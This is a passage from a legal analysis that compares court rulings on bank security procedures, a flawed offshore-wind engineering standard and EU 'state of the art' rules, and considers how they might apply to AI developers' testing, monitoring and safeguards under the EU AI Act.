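The Eighth Circuit ruled for the bank in *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014). In March 2010 thieves sent $440,000 to Cyprus from the account of Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for property sales. BancorpSouth had offered a procedure called dual control, which required a second employee to approve each payment. Choice had declined it in writing, partly because it sometimes had only one suitable person in the office. Under Article 4A, a customer that refuses a reasonable procedure and agrees in writing to use another can bear the loss.

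An AI developer could make much the same mistake as Ocean Bank by installing the best available monitor for its agents and assigning nobody to read the warnings. Even if the monitor flagged every harmful action, the developer would not have state-of-the-art protection. *Choice Escrow* is a weaker precedent for AI. A business that switches off a filter in its own account might fairly bear its own loss, but a member of the public harmed by the unfiltered model did not refuse any protection.

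### A standard with an error in it

A firm that carefully follows its industry's standard can still be liable if it promised a result. The Danish contractor MT Højgaard designed and installed the foundations for E.ON's Robin Rigg offshore wind farm in the Solway Firth. The contract required fitness for purpose and good industry practice, and it referred to J101, an international standard for offshore turbines published by the Norwegian classification body Det Norske Veritas (DNV). A technical annex also required a design that would ensure a lifetime of 20 years.

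J101 included an equation for the strength of the grouted joints that hold a turbine's foundation together. One value was wrong by a factor of about ten, so the joints were much weaker than the calculations suggested. DNV discovered the error in 2009, after MT Højgaard had finished the foundations, and the joints began to fail the next year. The companies agreed that the repairs cost €26.25 million but disagreed about who should pay.

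In *MT Højgaard v E.ON* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held MT Højgaard liable even though the trial judge had found that it was not negligent, since competent engineers relied on the J101 standard. Lord Neuberger pointed out that the contract described its technical requirements as a minimum and made the contractor responsible for identifying where the work needed something stricter. He explained that courts will generally hold a contractor to the result a contract requires, even if the contract also prescribes a design that cannot achieve it.

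An AI company could face this problem if a standard test contained an error. Suppose the test counts some dangerous answers as refusals, so a filter that stops 80% of attacks scores 95%. A company that promised a customer to "apply the standard test" has kept its promise, but one that promised to "stop at least 95% of attacks" has broken it, even though every competitor trusted the same test. The careful wording that makes a California safety framework hard to enforce would also protect a company in this situation.

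### How the readings compare

| Rule | Benchmark | Does cost count? | Relevant date | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 directive, development risk defence | Most advanced accessible knowledge | No | Product enters circulation | Producer |
| German design duty, airbag case | Measures ready for series production | Yes | Product enters the market | Claimant for the defect, manufacturer for undiscoverable risks |
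| 2024 directive, development risk defence | Objective scientific and technical knowledge | No | Release, and while the manufacturer keeps control | Manufacturer |
| GDPR, Article 32 | State of the art, weighed with other factors | Yes | Throughout the processing | Controller |
| Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A | Procedures that similar banks and customers generally use, among other factors | Indirectly | Time of the payment | Bank, for good faith and following the procedure |
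| E.ON's contract | The promised 20-year design life | No | The promised lifetime | E.ON, for the breach |

In these cases, courts consider cost when deciding which precautions a firm should have taken, but not when deciding what anyone could have known. That makes sense, because reading a published warning costs little, while acting on it may cost millions. The distinction also suggests that "state of the art" could have different meanings for an AI company's tests, which are meant to discover dangers, and its safeguards, which are meant to reduce them.

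Article 55 of the AI Act fits this distinction fairly well. Its requirement for evaluation tools does not mention cost, so the 1997 judgment supports holding a provider to the most advanced accessible testing methods, even if its competitors use older ones. The airbag judgment is a better guide to safeguards, which the Code requires to be "appropriate", because its test is whether a measure is ready for use and whether a court can reasonably expect it. The GDPR case is the closest precedent for high-risk systems and the marking of AI-generated content because the wording is so similar.

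### How far does this help with the AI Act?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on what "state of the art" means in the AI Act. The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models for only four months. If it fines a provider, the provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Scholars have started to suggest how judges might read "state of the art". Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), connects the phrase with the safety-regulation principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). On this reading, a company must keep reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. It may then accept the remaining risk if the system's benefits make that risk tolerable. If even state-of-the-art measures leave an unacceptable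 risk, the company should not deploy the system.

ALARP requires more than Hand's formula for negligence. Suppose a better filter costs €5 million a year and would prevent an expected €2 million of harm. The company may leave it out under Hand's formula, but under ALARP it must install the filter unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a court set that threshold at three times the benefit, the limit would be €6 million and the company would have to install the filter.

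Teichmann also argues that the acceptable residual risk shrinks as technology improves. Regulators might tolerate a bias in a hiring system while nobody knows how to remove it, but the bias is no longer acceptable once a workable method appears. A provider that has not solved a problem will struggle to defend itself if operators of similar systems have already solved it.

This is a sensible account of the rules for high-risk systems, Teichmann's main subject, but it goes beyond the Act's text in two respects. First, the Act does not mention gross disproportion. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", which a strict judge could read as leaving less room to consider cost. Second, Teichmann describes the state of the art partly through what competent peers do. After the airbag judgment, a German court would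 be wary of that, because competent peers may all be behind the state of the art. For general-purpose models, a comparison with peers would also fall short of the Code's definition.

The older cases have limits as precedents. The European Court of Justice normally gives terms in EU law their own uniform meaning, based on the wording, purpose and context of the provision. It could therefore read "state of the art" differently in the AI Act and the GDPR, and the airbag judgment would not bind it. Product liability also decides who pays for an injury, so a court may hold a careful manufacturer liable for a danger described in an obscure journal because somebody has to bear the loss. The court may hesitate to fine an AI provider for overlooking an equally obscure paper, since a fine is a punishment and companies should be able to tell in advance what conduct would lead to one.

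The burden of proof may not carry over to the AI Act either. The European Court of Justice placed it on the Bulgarian agency because the GDPR makes controllers responsible for demonstrating compliance. The AI Act requires something similar of providers that follow neither the Code nor a harmonised standard. But to fine a provider, the Commission would normally have to prove the infringement. It could demand documents, though a provider that kept good records of a weak decision might then be easier to fine than one that kept few.

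Another difference is that engineers may need years to make a new airbag sensor ready for series production, while an AI company might turn a published filter into a working product within weeks. A court can usually establish roughly when the sensor was ready. If an AI incident happened in the fifth week after the filter paper came out, the judge would have to decide, probably several years later and with experts who disagree, whether the filter was ready in the third week or the sixth. The most useful evidence could be the company's records from the time of when its engineers first read the paper, what their tests found, and why they decided to wait.
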